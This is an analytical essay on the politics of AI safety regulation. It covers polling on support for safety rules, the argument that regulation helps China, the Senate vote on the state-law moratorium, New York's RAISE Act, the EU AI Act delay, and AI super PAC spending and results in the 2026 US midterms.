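People sometimes support a rule despite its obvious burdens. Most Americans wanted vaccine trials, even though waiting for them was plainly a far greater burden than buckling a seat belt. One difference is that drivers can buckle up without an interlock, so the device gave careful drivers no added protection, whereas people can't test a vaccine at home. AI users are in the driver's position when a filter blocks a request they know is harmless, but they can't check for themselves whether a model would help someone else build a weapon.

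Who pays also seems to matter. Higher food prices put Californians off far more than higher state spending did, though the price rises were also much larger relative to a household's budget. Opponents of AI rules usually say that companies or the country will bear the cost. This evidence suggests that such a cost would worry people less than a cost to themselves.

The effect of an accident is the hardest to judge. Three Mile Island led to thousands of safety changes. The labelling campaign had no comparable event to point to, and nobody knows whether Proposition 37 would have passed if there had been one. Accidents don't necessarily turn people against a technology they think they need. After a serious AI accident, people could demand stricter rules and carry on using AI.

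Disputes picked for contrast cannot show how common each outcome is. To measure that, researchers would need to sample safety rules regardless of outcome, including the many that took effect without dispute.

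## The cost argument in campaigns and lawmaking

Legislators have to decide on safety rules, while few voters ever do. The White House, companies, and political groups with millions of dollars to spend on the next election tell legislators that these rules hold AI back. The argument could therefore shape the law even if it changed hardly any votes in elections.

### Who makes the argument

American politicians were worrying about losing the lead in AI to China long before ChatGPT. Mollenkamp, in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning in 2016 that giving up leadership to China or Russia would put the United States at a "technological disadvantage". President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan connected that worry to regulation, arguing that American companies had to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep the lead.

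Vice President Vance made a slightly different claim in Paris that year, saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes him alongside OpenAI, which told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Listeners probably hear the two claims as one, although Vance was talking about the health of the industry and OpenAI about a rival. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also argued that regulation would endanger the American lead.

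The same language appears in the mission of Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates.) The network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It opposes policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or make AI's benefits harder to obtain, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

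But many politicians who talk about a race with China want more rules of some kind. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, cited the race to argue for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the Republican Brian Mast cited it to support a bill requiring security mechanisms in certain chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Mollenkamp that the narrative is "used to unlock" policies that legislators should judge on their own merits. Blake Moore, a House Republican, worried that the phrase was losing its force because it had become so common.

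When Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump objected that China would gain. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a Utah science teacher who rejected Trump's reasoning, which she summarised as "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

The company leaders' position carries some weight because a slowdown would reduce their companies' sales, but each company also has an interest in a slowdown that binds its competitors. Their call shows that people who know the drawbacks of a slowdown well can still favor one, but not that those drawbacks are small.

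### The case on each side

The best reason to take the loss of capability seriously is that being first in AI could bring lasting advantages. The Action Plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. If that is right, a one-year delay could do damage that lasts for decades. An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer. If one built the same dangerous system anyway, Americans would have given up some capability for very little safety.

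Abiri, a law professor in China, replies that this reasoning depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects. The first is what he calls the durable lead assumption. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so an advantage gained by dropping safety rules might disappear within a year.

The other side can also use this figure, because a short delay could erase a country's 2% lead but not a much larger one. Abiri's conclusion follows if the lead is easy to regain or not worth much while it lasts, but not if some early advantage, such as control of global standards, persists after the performance gap has closed.

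He also disputes the assumption that rules slow innovation a great deal, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can make development smoother. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, including a 2017 review which found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is decent evidence that regulation doesn't always ruin an industry, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A factory can keep producing while it installs a filter, but a developer who must pass a test before release has to wait.

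The third assumption is that speed makes a country safer. Abiri thinks fewer safeguards would also help hostile states and terrorists, by giving them better tools for propaganda or biological weapons. This is his strongest point against the China argument, because it justifies rules even if national security matters most. However, it applies only to rules that keep those tools from an enemy.

A legislator can vote against a particular bill because she thinks it would cause more delay than its safety benefits justify. That belief is less extreme than the one Abiri attributes to his opponents, that every month of extra speed is worth more than any reduction in risk.

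### Three decisions about the law

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

The vote reflected less opposition to the cost argument than it appears to. Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Many opponents wanted to preserve states' power to protect children and musicians, and they could want this while still believing that rules slow AI down. Supporters failed again when they tried to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

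National polls showed large majorities for safety rules, including when the question mentioned slower development. These polls don't show that people opposed overriding state laws, because a voter might prefer one strict federal law to fifty state laws. But the moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them with a federal safety law, which is hard to reconcile with the support for safety rules in those polls. Industry groups continued to seek an override. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that an offshoot of Leading the Future planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation.

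New York's RAISE Act, one of the state laws at stake, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to a California law based on disclosure. These changes reduced the cost of complying, since a company could prepare much the same documents for both states.

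Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's national poll supported a bill requiring safety tests before release. The final New York law is milder, so the state moved in the direction the public favoured, but perhaps not as far. A national poll can't show whether New Yorkers would have wanted a stricter law.

The European Union had already passed a broad law, the AI Act, and was deciding when to apply it. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to begin in August 2026. That year, the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The postponement was part of a package meant to simplify digital rules and help European companies compete. Yet most respondents to an EU survey had wanted careful regulation, even if it placed some burden on developers.

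Competitiveness was only one reason for the 16-month delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also not ready, and someone who wants careful regulation might sensibly want them finished first. The survey didn't ask about a delay of this length, so nobody knows how many respondents would have objected.

Worries about cost led New York to narrow its law and Brussels to delay its own, but neither government gave up on regulating AI. Legislators may find it easier to accept a delay or an amendment on grounds of cost than to tell voters there should be no rules at all. Three well-known decisions are too few to establish that, particularly because bills that fail in committee get much less attention.

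### Where the campaign money went

The November 2026 midterms were the first in which AI groups spent heavily. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Each network supported candidates from both parties.

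AI industry money paid for both sides of the argument. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it didn't use the money for elections.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan's separate figures for the two sides add up to slightly more. The table shows this race and five others in which at least one group with a clear position on regulation took part. Its figures come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

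| Race | Groups wanting lighter rules | Groups wanting stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
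| Colorado 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Micah Lasher, who defeated Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. At most, Leading the Future kept one energetic author of AI laws out of Congress, and Bores might have lost anyway.

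The losing candidates in the five general elections were all Republicans, in a bad year for the party. The side that wanted lighter AI rules supported Graham and the side that wanted stronger ones supported Marques, but both lost. Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side lost.

White's totals for the technology industry are even less useful for judging AI groups' spending. In the competitive races decided by the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race.

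### Advertisements that left out AI

Voters who saw the advertisements often wouldn't have learned that the AI industry had paid for them. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, referred to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China but never mentioned AI directly, according to a CNN report carried by KION. The Texas Tribune (2026) also found AI groups running advertisements in the state that didn't mention AI.

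In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement in Texas praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior", and another in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". The groups that supported the two men both belonged to Leading the Future's network.

A few advertisements did mention regulation. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". AI groups spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican senator there, Roger Marshall. In *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, Gold (2026) reports that a pro-regulation group planned to spend $2.5 million on advertisements against Marshall and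 Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, both of whom lost.

The omission of AI suggests that campaign professionals didn't expect the cost argument to win many votes. They may also have thought that primary voters care more about loyalty to their party than about any policy. Voters hardly heard the argument, so the election results can't show how people respond to it. Even if all of these candidates had won, their victories would have been poor evidence that voters believe safety rules help China.

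Opponents of the industry had an easier message. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat Graham in South Carolina, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and presented her as more interested in data centres than in the cost of living. This was also an argument about cost, but it concerned the cost to voters of building AI rather than the cost of regulating it.

### How many voters cared

Pollsters got very different answers about how much AI mattered, mostly because they asked different questions. The table draws on five sources from 2026: Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Reason's *It was a data center election after all*, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development*, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* and PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*.

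| Poll, 2026 | What voters were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poll for a group launched by Bores, September | 13 issues they might care about | AI came last |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres |
| AP Voter Poll, November | The most important issue facing the country | About 40% named the economy and 30% the state of democracy |
| CBS News exit polls, November | Whether data centres were a major factor in their vote | Over half said they were |
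| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% named AI, the lowest of the options |

These results can all be right. Someone choosing a single issue will probably pick the economy, but the same person can also call data centres a major factor, along with six other things. Some people who named the economy may also have been thinking of data centres, since many Americans blame them for higher electricity bills.

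Opposition to a data centre, though, is weak evidence of how voters feel about a law on testing AI models. A voter who worries about noise and higher bills might have no opinion on whether a developer should publish a safety plan. If only 1% to 3% named AI or data centres as their main concern, the share who voted mainly on safety rules must have been tiny. Bores's group had reason to want AI to rank highly, which makes its low figure especially believable.

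People did act when they could vote on the question directly. On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and similar projects, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in those places.

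The places that held votes were presumably ones where data centres had already caused trouble, so the 40 victories may exaggerate national feeling. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, pointed out that some parts of the country want the investment. A state-wide vote on an AI safety law would also be different because opponents could attack the wording and exemptions of a long law, as they did with California's Proposition 37, whereas a ban on a data centre is easy to understand.

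### Why the results don't reveal causes

After the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, or 87%, were "AI boosters" by its own scoring. Showing whether enthusiasm for AI hurt them would also require the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. The comparison should also be between similar districts, because Republicans in marginal seats were at risk whatever their views on AI.

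Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. A simpler reason for Republican losses was that most voters seemed tired of Donald Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The CBS exit polls found that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. But most Republican voters opposed one too and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so for them, at least, party mattered more than the data centre.

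Reason attributes part of the Republican defeat to data centres, but it also reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The message may have failed, Democrats may have used it in harder races, or it may have gained them little because Republicans had also turned against data centres.

The super PACs' choice of races also makes their influence hard to measure. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats that its candidates were going to win anyway. Counting those victories would overstate the network's influence, while counting only its defeats in competitive races would understate it. Estimating its influence would require comparing candidates with and without its support who had the same chance of winning before it spent the money.

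### Why laws lag behind opinion

One possible reason federal law doesn't match public opinion is that politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't decide votes. The polls on voters' priorities support this. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll, told Mollenkamp in spring 2026 that he hadn't seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety.

Even voters who cared about the issue might not have known whom to support. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, 33% said neither party would handle AI well, 20% favoured the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Newsweek gave the average Republican and Democratic member of Congress similar scores on AI safety and regulation, so a voter who wanted a testing law couldn't do much for it by switching parties. The scores were far apart only on data centres.

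If low priority explains the gap, politicians should move towards the public when an issue becomes more prominent. Something like this happened with data centres. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of them as the election approached. He was guessing at their motives because he hadn't seen their private polling, but the timing is consistent with this explanation.

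Lawmakers can ignore the public because voters give the issue low priority, but they still need a reason to do so. They might sincerely put more weight on innovation than voters do, as elites did in the seven-country experiment, though few of those elites could have been legislators. Lawmakers' speeches about China are weak evidence of what they believe, since a politician who opposes regulation for other reasons would say the same things. Researchers could survey legislators confidentially about how many months they expect a testing law to delay new models, and ask their voters the same question.

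The third explanation is that the industry has better access to lawmakers than the public does. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. It argues that such spending shapes what politicians do in office and that lobbying continues this influence after the election. The money spent on safe seats fits this explanation better than the idea that donors are trying to change who wins. White describes backing near-certain winners as a way to buy or reward loyalty.

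Leading the Future most wants Congress to override state laws, but despite the group's access, its network and allies had not persuaded Congress to do so by November 2026. This may be partly because AI companies disagree, and a legislator who offends Leading the Future can hope for help from Public First. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

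Congress has passed neither the safety law that most voters say they want nor the bill much of the industry wants, which would override state AI laws. Any major law is hard to pass, which would explain both failures whatever legislators believe and whoever paid for their campaigns. This difficulty would also help companies that want few federal rules, because few exist now. But it hurts the industry in states that have passed AI laws, because the industry needs Congress to pass a bill to override those laws.
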